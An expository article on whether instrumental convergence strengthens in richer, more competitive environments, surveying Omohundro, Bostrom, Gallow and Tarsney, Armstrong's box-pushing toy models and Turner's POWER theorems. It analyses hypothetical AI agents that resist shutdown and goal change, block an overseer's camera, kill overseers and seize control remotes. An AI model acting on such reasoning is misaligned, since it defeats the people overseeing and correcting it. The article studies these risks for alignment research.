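# Does instrumental convergence grow stronger in richer and more competitive environments?

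## Instrumental convergence and three ways to measure its strength

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that computes digits of pi both need energy, would both do better with more computing power, and both stop achieving anything once switched off. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the thesis mainly to predict the behavior of advanced artificial intelligence. If it is true, people can predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its goal.

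### Goals, utilities and policies

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because of what it leads to. For example, a traveler buys a plane ticket to reach San Francisco and would have no use for the ticket if the trip were canceled. An instrumental goal is convergent if it serves a wide range of final goals.

Decision theorists represent a final goal by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent values more. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, use a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent passes through. The agent then aims for the largest total over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A utility function over final outcomes can express any ranking of them, but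 a discounted sum of rewards already assumes something about what the agent cares about. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) counts this assumption among the limits of the existing theorems on power-seeking.

Agents seldom know for certain what an act will bring about. The expected utility of an act is the utility of each outcome it might produce, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up. An act with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.8 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.5. A policy is a complete rule of conduct, which fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet, and the optimal policy for a goal is the one with the highest expected utility. In symbols, with U for the utility function and π for a policy:

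π* = argmax E[U | π]

Here "argmax" picks out whichever available policy makes the quantity largest.

### The thesis and its history

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. He predicted that such systems will model and improve themselves, work out their goals, express them as utility functions, and guard those functions against change. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

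In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) illustrated the drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, since nothing in its utility function counts against theft. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) sorted the drives into four groups (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) and added that the robot would resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because checkers would take time away from chess.

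All this assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and Omohundro argued that advanced systems would come to do so. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without improving its position by its own standards. Other agents can also make money from it by offering bets that it willingly accepts and is certain to lose on. Rivals in a market therefore have a reason to find an agent's inconsistencies, and in biological evolution natural selection tends to remove them. In this argument, competition pushes agents toward consistency but not yet toward any particular means. Later writers have been less convinced. An agent that doesn't expect to be offered such bets, or that simply declines them, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent. Tarsney doubts that the threat of sure losses forces agents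 to maximize expected utility, and adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and the wording that its critics start from. Some things, he wrote, are convergent: an agent that obtains them has a better chance of achieving its goal, and this holds for many different final goals and in many different situations. He took this to imply that such things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five:

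- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of its final goals from alteration, because a future self with other goals would work toward those instead;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values;
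- resource acquisition, because with mature technology matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

The list matters only if final goals vary. Bostrom supplied that premise with a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without feeling any urge to, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

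Neither writer offered a universal law. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes convergence as a claim about what agents do by default, or what most of them do. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without using superconductors will not build superconducting cables, however useful most other agents find them. The entry adds that convergence grows stronger as agents get better at choosing means. For example, two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones with different quirks. Comparisons between environments therefore have to hold the agents' ability fixed, so that differences in ability are not mistaken for effects of the environment.

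### Stronger in what sense?

A further claim, from a toy model posted on the web forum LessWrong, is that instrumental convergence grows stronger as an environment becomes richer and more competitive, and as success in it brings higher rewards. Richness here means the number and variety of available outcomes, tools and actions. Competition means the presence of rival agents, and perhaps also a process that removes agents that do badly.

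The founding texts do not settle whether this is so. Omohundro thought that the presence of other agents gives an agent reason to acquire resources quickly, because whoever takes a resource first keeps it from everyone else. Bostrom remarked that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that a latecomer may find none left. He added that the strategic considerations are complicated in ways nobody yet fully understands. Both views could be true of the same world, because competition could give more kinds of agent a reason to take resources early while each agent sacrifices less to get them or ends up with fewer.

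That possibility shows that the answer depends on what "stronger" means, and the word has at least three readings. *Breadth* is the share of final goals that favor a given behavior in a given environment. *Sacrifice* is how much risk or lost goal attainment an agent accepts to carry out the behavior. *Extent* is how far the agent takes it, from a modest gain in resources to control over everyone else. The main distinctions in the philosophical literature are similar, though it does not use these names.

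### Breadth

There are infinitely many possible final goals, so "most goals" has no meaning without a way of counting them. Arbital suggests writing utility functions as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and excluding those that take too much computation to be usable. A class of strategies is convergent if, for at least 90% of the remaining programs, the best policy that an agent could find lies in that class. Arbital acknowledges that the 90% threshold is arbitrary and that the judgment rests on intuition, so nobody has to carry out the count.

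Philosophers have preferred to draw goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. He represents that ignorance with three conditions: the expected satisfaction of her desires is the same for every possible world, our uncertainty is symmetric around that value (exceeding it by some amount is as likely as falling short by the same amount), and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. Tarsney makes weaker assumptions. His "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change the probability, no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and indifference between all outcomes has probability zero. He does not require the utilities of different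 outcomes to be independent.

Both constructions measure a share of *possible* goals. The goals developers actually give machines may be very unrepresentative of these, since a system trained for a task is presumably more likely to end up caring about that task than about an arbitrary alternative. Gallow calls this a fair concern and sets it aside for the sake of argument. High breadth among random goals is therefore evidence about what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's aims, and it becomes weaker as we learn more about them.

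Gallow measures convergence against a baseline. If Sia chooses from a menu of *n* acts and we have no reason to expect one rather than another, each has a probability of 1/*n*. Gallow counts an act as convergent if its probability is higher than that, which is a deliberately undemanding standard. With four acts, the baseline is 25%, so an act that 40% of random goals favor counts as convergent, even though Sia will probably do something else.

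The baseline depends on how many acts are available, which makes it unreliable for comparing poor environments with rich ones. An act that 30% of goals favor is below the baseline when there are two acts and three times the baseline when there are ten, even though the same share of goals favors it. Grouping acts together creates the opposite problem. Suppose one environment offers one act that gathers resources and one that does not, and a richer environment adds nine new ways of gathering resources. An agent that picks at random gathers resources half the time in the first environment and ten times out of eleven in the second, only because more of the available acts carry that label. Arbital makes a related point that "acquire resources" is a much safer candidate for convergence than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", because there is very probably something better than the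 narrow strategy.

Tarsney avoids the problem of menu size by considering only choices between two options. Each option leads to a position from which the agent will make further choices, and a candidate goal, such as power, is a way of ranking these positions. He distinguishes three grades:

- *Weak convergence*: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower.
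- *Strict convergence*: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- *Absolute convergence*: it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each grade must hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets Tarsney's conditions, so a ranking cannot qualify because of one favorable distribution. He finds that the grade power reaches depends on how one defines power. All three grades measure breadth, meaning how probable it is that an agent prefers one position to another. It can be certain that an agent prefers a position even if the agent cares very little about the difference.

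Breadth is also measured in one environment at a time. Gallow knows of a natural probability distribution over desires, but not over all the decisions an agent might face. A claim about richer environments in general requires a way to weight environments, just as a claim about most goals requires a way to weight goals.

### Cost borne

Gallow mainly objects to Bostrom's step from what would be valuable to have to what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in his own projects, but he says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. Whether an agent should pursue something useful also depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to succeed, what failure would be like, and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow calls the claim about what is useful to have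 the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and the claim about what is rational to pursue the instrumental convergence thesis proper. He argues that informal discussions rely on a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easy claim and then proceeds as if they had defended a hard one.

One of his examples illustrates the gap. Suppose Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. More computing power and better technology might help if they came free and immediately, but stopping to acquire them would delay the milk. Arbital makes the same point with plane tickets. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco gets the traveler there and is better than staying home, but it is a poor choice when someone else sells the ticket for $400. To show that a strategy is convergent, one has to compare it with the best alternative that leaves it out.

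The complaint is logically sound, but it applies better to Bostrom's summary than to the rest of his paper. Bostrom wrote that an agent must weigh the benefits of better technology against the effort and resources needed to obtain it and learn to use it, and that an agent with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. His case for large-scale resource acquisition rests on the prediction that acquiring resources will take less investment. Once a civilization can build self-reproducing space probes, a single launch is enough to gradually settle a large part of the universe, so even resources of slight value become worth acquiring.

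Some of Gallow's interlocutors have generalized this to suppose that everything costs a superintelligence less. He replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. This reply works against the blanket assumption but is weaker against Bostrom's prediction, because part of the cost of any means is the progress toward its goal that the agent gives up in the meantime. If a new process lets a paperclip maker obtain its steel in a tenth of the time, it gives up fewer paperclips to get the steel, and we can conclude this without assuming any desires beyond the goal we have already given it.

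One of Tarsney's examples can put a number on the cost an agent will bear. The agent can settle for a weaker position, or it can gamble: with probability *p* it ends up with a bad outcome, and otherwise it reaches a stronger position. Write *u*(strong), *u*(weak) and *u*(bad) for the expected utility of each. The gamble is worth taking as long as

*p* < (*u*(strong) − *u*(weak)) / (*u*(strong) − *u*(bad)).

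If the bad outcome is worth 0, the weak position 0.80 and the strong position 0.90, an agent will accept up to about an 11% risk of the bad outcome to reach the strong position. If the strong position is worth only 0.81, the agent will accept up to about 1.2%. In both cases, the agent would choose the strong position if doing so carried no risk. Counting the goals that favor the strong position therefore wouldn't distinguish the two agents, even though one will accept about nine times as much risk as the other.

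### Extent

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates value from pursuit, and he distinguishes three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument that AI will take over the world needs the third claim, which evidence for the first two does not establish.

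Thorstad uses money to illustrate how breadth shrinks as extent grows. Nearly everyone pursues some money, but far fewer people would rob a bank, even if they were guaranteed to get away with it, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over mankind. He attributes this to people having several goals at once, including the welfare of others and respect for the law, so each further step toward wealth makes them give up something else they value. Extent therefore depends partly on these tradeoffs, since an agent stops when the next unit is worth less to it than what it would have to give up.

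An agent with a single goal may have no such stopping point, even if that goal is modest. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but if nothing else has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring the means to check. More generally, according to Arbital, a utility function leads an agent to use all available energy if, for every plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more unit of energy.

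The condition is strong, and goals can fail to meet it. The Arbital entry describes an agent whose task takes only bounded effort and whose utility function also penalizes side effects. This agent would take what the task required and stop. The 32-paperclip agent lacks that penalty, and Bostrom's example depends on extra resources having no relevant drawback for the agent. If using them reduced the agent's utility even slightly, it would stop checking fairly soon, because the benefit of each further check shrinks toward zero. So the evidence that almost every agent would want *some* more resources doesn't establish how much more, which is what most of the alarm is about.

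### Two invented environments

An invented example shows how the measures can rank two environments differently. Suppose there are ten possible final goals, and in each environment an agent can gather a resource before pursuing its goal. Gathering means giving up some immediate payoff in the expectation of getting back more later. In environment 1, six of the ten goals favor gathering, and agents with those goals would give up as much as 30% of their payoff to do it. In environment 2, nine goals favor gathering, but agents with those goals would give up at most 5%.

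On breadth, convergence is stronger in environment 2, by nine goals to six. On cost borne it is much weaker there. What an observer would see depends on the price of the resource:

| Price of gathering, as a share of payoff | Goals whose holders gather in environment 1 | Goals whose holders gather in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 10% | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

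Environment 2 looks more convergent at a price of 3%, but at 10% the behavior no longer occurs there. The table in effect gives two demand curves that cross. An observer could rank the environments without specifying the resource's price only if one curve lay above the other at every price.

Extent can also vary independently. The nine kinds of agent in environment 2 might each take a single unit and stop, or take everything they can reach in return for the 5% they give up, and the figures are compatible with either. Two researchers could study the same pair of environments and report opposite trends without either being wrong, if one counted goals and the other measured sacrifices. Anyone who reports that more options, more rivals or higher rewards strengthen convergence has to specify which of the three they measured.

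## The toy model from which the claim comes

The claim that richer and more competitive environments strengthen instrumental convergence comes from a short thought experiment about box-pushing robots. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published it on LessWrong as *Toy model: convergent instrumental goals* on February 25, 2016. He wanted to illustrate six of Omohundro's drives, including the drive to prevent counterfeit utility (signs of success without the success). He reasoned about what each robot would do and didn't simulate any of them. Neither of the post's two comments examined the argument.

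In this model, a robot "wants" something if getting it would raise the robot's expected reward. In his talk *Toy Models of Superintelligence Control Problem*, the investor Jaan Tallinn (2016) recommended such models because people tend to project human psychology, such as evil intent, onto AI.

### The earlier box-pushing world

The post extends a model that Armstrong had published in September 2015. In *A toy model of the control problem*, a robot called B moves around a grid and pushes blocks toward a hole. Its programmers want exactly one block in the hole. They give B a reward of 1 if it has put a block there by the end of the task, and they subtract a tiny amount, ε, for each step. Because of noise, each block in the hole has only a 99% chance of triggering the reward, so B does slightly better with more blocks. With *n* blocks in the hole, B's chance of getting the reward is

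1 − 0.01ⁿ

This is 0.99 with one block, 0.9999 with two, and 0.999999999999 with all six.

A simple overseer called A watches through a camera pointed along the bottom row of the grid, and switches B off as soon as it sees a block in the hole. If B plans well enough and its model of the world includes A, it pushes one block in front of the camera, pushes the others into the hole, and finishes with the block that was in the way, so A switches B off only after all the blocks are in the hole.

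How many blocks B pushes depends on ε. The second block adds 0.0099 to its expected reward, but the sixth adds only about one ten-billionth. If pushing the sixth block takes ten steps, B gains from pushing it only if ε is below about one hundred-billionth. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, B goes to extremes only because continuing has almost no downside.

Tallinn then changed the model so that the robot could eliminate its overseer. *Visualization of the AI Control Problem* (Sats, 2017) describes a version in which the overseer cannot move but can stop the robot at any time, and the robot eliminates the overseer by entering its square. The robot loses one point per move and earns 100 for each of three boxes it delivers. If the overseer stops it after one box, the robot misses out on up to 200 points. On an open 10-by-10 grid, even a detour from one corner to the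 opposite one and back takes only 36 moves. The robot therefore scores higher by eliminating the overseer unless the other two boxes are very hard to deliver.

In programmed versions of these models, the robot's behavior depends heavily on details. In Armstrong's own animated version, *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017), a robot that plans to a depth of 6 delivers one box and is switched off. At a depth of 17 it starts blocking the camera, and at 20 it finds the most efficient way to deliver every box. One commenter on that version recalled experimenting with a demo in which the robot's best move, under the rules as written, was to do exactly what the humans wanted.

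*AI Risk Demos*, a set of notes on programming Tallinn's versions, works through several such details. If the robot's model of the world leaves out what the overseer does, the robot has no reason to eliminate the overseer. If the robot can use one move to disable the overseer's control over it, it will do so only when its own movements are noisy enough that it might otherwise fail to reach the overseer in time. How much a robot will give up can therefore change even when its goal stays the same. But each of these programs has a single robot with a single goal, so none of them can show whether robots with different goals would behave alike.

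### Four robots, two overseers and four objects

Convergence is a claim about different goals, so the 2016 post introduces four robots:

- **B** earns a reward for each box it pushes into a marked square, where the box disappears and leaves room for another.
- **B-** has exactly the opposite goal, so every box in the square counts against it.
- **BA** has the same goal as the overseers, who want one box in the square and no more.
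- **BA#** wants to keep the overseers safe, or as many of them as possible.

Armstrong also enlarges the grid and puts two overseers in it, each with a remote control. A robot that runs over an overseer kills it and gains its remote. Two other objects lie on the grid for any robot to pick up. Each object stands for one or more of Omohundro's drives:

| Object | What it does | Drive it stands for |
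|---|---|---|
| Crystal ball | Helps its holder predict other agents, for example by letting it move last, after seeing their choices | Improving oneself; being rational |
| Winged shoes | Make their wearer much faster than the other agents | Acquiring resources; using them efficiently, if the shoes have a limited number of charges |
| Off remote | Switches robots off | Acquiring resources, if it works on every robot; self-protection, if it works only on the robot that seizes it |
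| Goal remote | Replaces a robot's goal with that of another robot | Acquiring resources, if it works on every robot; protecting one's utility function and preventing counterfeit utility, if it works only on the robot that seizes it |

If a robot seizes a remote that works only on that robot and then never presses it, the robot is protecting itself, even though survival is not part of its reward. This is the best idea in the model because it turns an abstract drive into behavior an observer could watch for.

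### Each robot on its own

Armstrong first considers each robot on its own. B wants to kill the overseers if it can get away with it, since they would stop it after one box. Armstrong is less sure about B-, even though its goal is opposed to theirs. If no other robot is around, B- can get the best possible result by leaving the boxes alone, so it has a reason to attack only if the overseers could move boxes themselves or create agents that could. Both robots would want the shoes and the crystal ball if these made it easier to get rid of the overseers.

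BA has no conflict with overseers who understand the situation, because they share its goal. But if there is any chance that they will mistakenly switch it off before it delivers its box, it gains by killing them, provided that doing so carries no risk. It might also kill them afterward to make sure no second box follows.

BA# would kill one overseer only to save the other, for instance if it expected the overseers to do something dangerous, such as building a robot like B.

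Armstrong calls these results "only mildly supportive" of convergence because each robot's behavior depends so much on the situation. That is fair, but B- supports convergence more strongly than he allows. An overseer can use the goal remote to turn B- into a robot that does push boxes, which meets his own condition for an attack. So when the overseers are well informed, two of the four robots have a reason to kill at least one overseer.

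### All four robots together

Armstrong then puts one copy of each robot into the same grid and makes the overseers less capable than the robots. He suggests modeling this by having the overseers occasionally press a random button on their remotes. B, B- and BA now all want to kill both overseers and take the remotes, using the shoes and the crystal ball to help. They would do so even if each remote worked only on the robot that seized it, because a robot can't carry out its goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it.

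BA# wants nearly the same thing, but it would kill only one overseer, then use that overseer's remote to switch off or change the other robots. Suppose each overseer has a probability *q* of surviving if BA# does nothing, and the remaining overseer has a probability *s* of surviving if BA# kills the other. Doing nothing saves 2*q* overseers on average and killing one saves *s*, so BA# kills when

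*s* > 2*q*

If *s* is 0.9, BA# kills an overseer whenever *q* is below 0.45. With three other robots trying to kill both overseers, *q* could easily be that low. When the overseers are safe, *q* is close to 1, so the condition can't hold. BA# accepts a larger loss than any other robot in the model, since it destroys half of what it cares about to save the rest.

Armstrong concludes that more kinds of agents will adopt the same means as an environment becomes richer and more competitive and as the rewards for success grow, even when those means temporarily conflict with the agents' goals. His two cases differ in the direction he describes, but he never varies the size of the rewards, so the model doesn't support the part of the claim about rewards.

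The robots also differ more than the conclusion suggests. All four want a remote, but they don't go equally far to control everything else. If BA# takes the off remote and switches off the others, the surviving overseer still has the goal remote and might turn BA# into B by accident. The safest option for BA# may then be to switch itself off too, so staying on is only a temporary aim for it. B- may not need to kill both overseers. If the goal remote works on every robot, B- can seize it, turn the other three into copies of itself, and ignore the overseer with the off remote, because switching robots off never puts a box in the square.

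### Changing one feature at a time

In his second case, Armstrong adds rival robots and makes the overseers erratic. Either change might explain the result, so the table below separates them. It shows whether each robot has a reason to kill at least one overseer, assuming both remotes work on every robot. "Informed" overseers know each robot's goal and use their remotes well enough to stop an attack in time.

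| Situation | B | B- | BA | BA# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone, informed overseers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robot alone, erratic overseers | Yes | Yes | Usually | Depends on the odds |
| Four robots, informed overseers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Four robots, erratic overseers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding rivals while the overseers remain informed changes none of the answers. B and B- already had a reason to attack. BA can leave the rivals to the overseers, who share its goal, and BA# can see that the overseers can defend themselves.

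Making the overseers erratic changes BA's behavior even when it is alone. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that a random press switches BA off or changes its goal, and that delivering the box takes 20 steps. If BA goes straight for the box, there is about an 18% chance that this happens before it finishes. If BA can reach and kill both overseers in 10 steps and then deliver the box safely, the risk falls to just under 10%. If reaching them takes 30 steps, the risk on the way is about 26%, so BA delivers the box first and deals with the overseers afterward, if at all.

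BA# is harder to predict when it is alone with erratic overseers. The only danger to the two overseers is that a random press turns BA# into a robot that kills them, while a press of the off remote would make them both safe. If the first press is equally likely to do either, waiting saves one overseer on average, the same number BA# would save by killing one of them. Adding rivals breaks this tie, because the overseers are then also in danger from three other robots.

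Most of the increase in breadth therefore comes from the overseers' unreliability, which is neither richness nor competition in the usual sense. Rivals make the difference only for BA#. But this result assumes that informed overseers can stop B from running them over. If they knew which robot was which but were too slow to stop B, B would end up with the remotes, and BA and BA# would each have a reason to get one first. Rivals would then be enough to make all four robots go after the remotes, even if no overseer ever pressed a wrong button. Competition does have the effect Armstrong describes when something powerful is available to whoever reaches it first.

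The remotes matter more than any other object. Without them, the overseers can't interfere with any robot, and no robot has a reason to kill the overseers, even though the grid still contains four robots with conflicting goals, a pair of winged shoes and a crystal ball. If only the goal remote is missing, B- has no reason to kill the overseers when it is alone, since being switched off suits it. It still has a reason to kill them when B is present, because it needs the off remote to stop B.

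Armstrong had described a similar effect a month earlier in *A toy model of the treacherous turn*. In that model, a robot earns hearts, which a shopkeeper dispenses from a machine. Without precautions, the robot could just walk to the machine and use it. Once the shopkeeper has an ice wall and a button that kills the robot, the only effective way for the robot to get the maximum reward is to kill the shopkeeper first. Adding precautions to an environment can therefore create a motive for violence.

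Taking away the shoes makes killing an overseer slower but doesn't change which robots want to do it, except that a robot that was just fast enough might no longer find it worthwhile. The same is mostly true of the crystal ball, but the ball gives Armstrong's claim about competition some support because it predicts other agents. Such predictions are useless to a robot whose results don't depend on anyone else, and they become more valuable as more agents get in the robot's way.

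### An object that only one robot can use

The four objects are also all general-purpose tools. Speed, foresight, and control over other robots would help with almost any goal. If an environment becomes richer by gaining such tools, we would expect more agents to want the same things.

Suppose we replace the winged shoes with a machine that makes new boxes, so that the environment contains just as many objects as before. In the crowded version all four robots wanted the shoes, but only B has any use for more boxes. BA needs a single box and already has plenty to choose from, BA# doesn't care about boxes, and B- wants as few as possible in the square. If we add the machine to a grid where each robot is alone, it gives B something new to do and leaves the other three as they were, so breadth does not rise.

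The machine has a different effect when the robots share the grid. B- and BA would now want to keep B away from it, because extra boxes could spoil their goals. Three of the four robots would therefore want control of the machine, though only one wants to use it. In this example, convergence comes from conflict over the extra object, not from the object itself. Adding more robots isn't enough, because the effect depends on their goals being incompatible. Four copies of BA would agree that one box is enough and have no reason to fight over the machine.

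More options can even remove a convergent behavior. In the model, a robot can get a remote only by running over its holder. If robots could also snatch a remote without hurting anyone, BA# would take both remotes and leave both overseers alive, and the other robots could make themselves safe in the same way. All four might still converge on seizing the remotes, but killing overseers would no longer be the common means. As in Arbital's example of mining with pickaxes, a new alternative displaces a narrowly described strategy more easily than a broadly described one.

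### The bargaining that the post leaves out

Armstrong says that situations with several agents involve negotiations, which are hard to model, but that it is still clear what each robot would want to do. He mentions Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) and blackmail as possible approaches, but doesn't work through either. This omission matters because what a robot would take if nobody resisted can differ from what it does when others are trying to take the same thing.

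Some of the robots could probably reach an agreement. One box in the square and two living overseers would fully satisfy BA, BA# and the overseers. If BA and BA# could trust each other and act together, they might protect the overseers from B and B- without killing anyone, although they would still have to deal with the random button presses. B and B- have nothing to offer each other, since every box that B gains is a loss for B-. The post doesn't specify whether the robots can make binding agreements or how quickly each can reach a remote, and these determine whether all four robots in the crowded grid attack the overseers or BA and BA# form a coalition against B and B-.

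*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already introduced a more formal model by the researchers Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In it, an agent takes a sequence of actions that use up resources and may produce new ones. They argue that under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, and describe their theorems as mathematically easy and not meant to be surprising. A passage reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* adds that such agents will also trade and cooperate, but only under certain conditions. Armstrong's robots can't trade, so his model can't show when a rival would be worth more to them as a partner.

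## More options: why a richer environment could strengthen convergence

Armstrong's grid contains four robots, and he picked their goals. The direct way to find out what *most* goals favor is to work out the best policy for every reward function an environment allows. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) show how to compare goals with one another without solving for any of them. Their method rests on the idea that if one path leads to more outcomes than another, the agent's favorite outcome is more likely to lie along the first path. This idea is the best reason to expect richer environments to strengthen convergence.

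### A fork with three ways out

They describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. They represent the agent's goal as a reward function with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. As γ approaches 1, the agent's objective depends almost entirely on its long-run average reward.

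In their main example, an agent starts at a fork, to which it can never return, and chooses among three ways out:

- *Shutdown* is a single state that the agent never leaves.
- *The left room* has two spots. The agent can stay in the first as long as it likes, but whenever it visits the second it has to leave again on the next step.
- *The right room* also has two spots, and the agent can stay in either.

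The right room offers everything the left room does, plus the option of staying in the second spot.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the average value that an agent can obtain from a state *s* across many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R is a reward function, and V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects starting from *s*. E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

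Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so POWER there is 1/2. In the right room it can have the better of two rewards forever. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so POWER in either spot is 2/3. In the first spot of the left room, POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

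With γ at 0.9, this is about 0.588. It is lower than in the right room because, when the second spot has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step.

Each additional option raises POWER by less than the one before. If an agent can move to any of *k* spots and stay there, its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.90 for 9 spots and 0.99 for 99.

### Counting goals by rearranging them

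POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal included rewards shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. So the theorems compare each goal with its own rearrangements instead of relying on one favored set of goals.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the method with a version of Pac-Man simplified to three outcomes. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. One possible goal assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. These numbers can be arranged over the outcomes in six ways, each of which is a different goal. Two put the 10 on death and four put it on a fruit, so four of the six goals favor staying alive.

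The six goals form what mathematicians call an orbit. In the theorems, a comparison holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. The same definition applies to probability distributions over goals. It weights every member of an orbit equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others.

At the fork, the method swaps the rewards in the left room with those of the matching spots in the right room. This turns every goal that favors going left into one that favors going right, and no two goals become the same one, so at least as many goals favor right as left. In fact, more goals favor right, because some put the highest reward on the spot where only the right room lets the agent stay.

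This reasoning leads to two theorems, both of which hold at every discount rate:

- *States with more options have more POWER.* If the futures available from one state include a copy of the futures available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions of goals.
- *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Suppose the futures that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can reach either set only by taking the corresponding action now. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many goals as the second.

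A "future" here means the amount of discounted time the agent spends in each state. Gallow starts from different assumptions and also finds a bias toward acts that leave more choices for later.

These symmetries require an exact copy of every future, and Turner and colleagues describe them as hard to satisfy. For agents that care only about long-run average reward, they prove a third result that applies more widely, because only the places where the agent might end up have to match. It implies that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, if they could settle in at least two others instead. Shutdown is one such state, and standing still in the middle of a room is another. The result concerns only where agents end up, so a robot could still pass through that spot on its way somewhere else.

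For the fork, we can calculate the exact shares. The table assumes independent, uniform rewards and an agent with γ very close to 1.

| Way out | What the agent can do in the long run | POWER | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right room | Stay in either of two spots | 0.667 | 47.1% |
| Left room | Stay in one spot, or alternate between two | 0.583 | 29.4% |
| Shutdown | Nothing else | 0.500 | 23.5% |

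Avoiding shutdown is the better choice for about 76% of goals. The right room is better than the left room for about 60% of goals and better than shutdown for about 67%, but it is the best of the three options for less than half.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always optimal for more goals, either. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for two-thirds. The agent can still reach every state where it could settle after the second action if it takes the first. But for most goals, the best place to settle is one of these shared states, and getting there through the higher-POWER state takes longer.

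### Two doors

A simpler example shows how breadth changes as options multiply. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and cares only about where it ends up. One final outcome lies behind the second door and *k* lie behind the first. If the values of the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, with no ties, then each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. The first door is therefore the right choice for

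*k*/(*k* + 1)

of all goals. The share is 50% when *k* is 1, 75% when it is 3, 90% when it is 9, and 99% when it is 99. (POWER follows the same formula only because the rewards above were uniform. The share of goals comes out the same for any continuous distribution.)

If there are *m* outcomes behind the second door, the share becomes *k*/(*k* + *m*). What matters then is where the richness is added:

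| Change to the environment | Behind first door | Behind second door | Goals favoring first door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 90 more outcomes behind the first door | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 90 more outcomes behind the second door | 9 | 91 | 9% |
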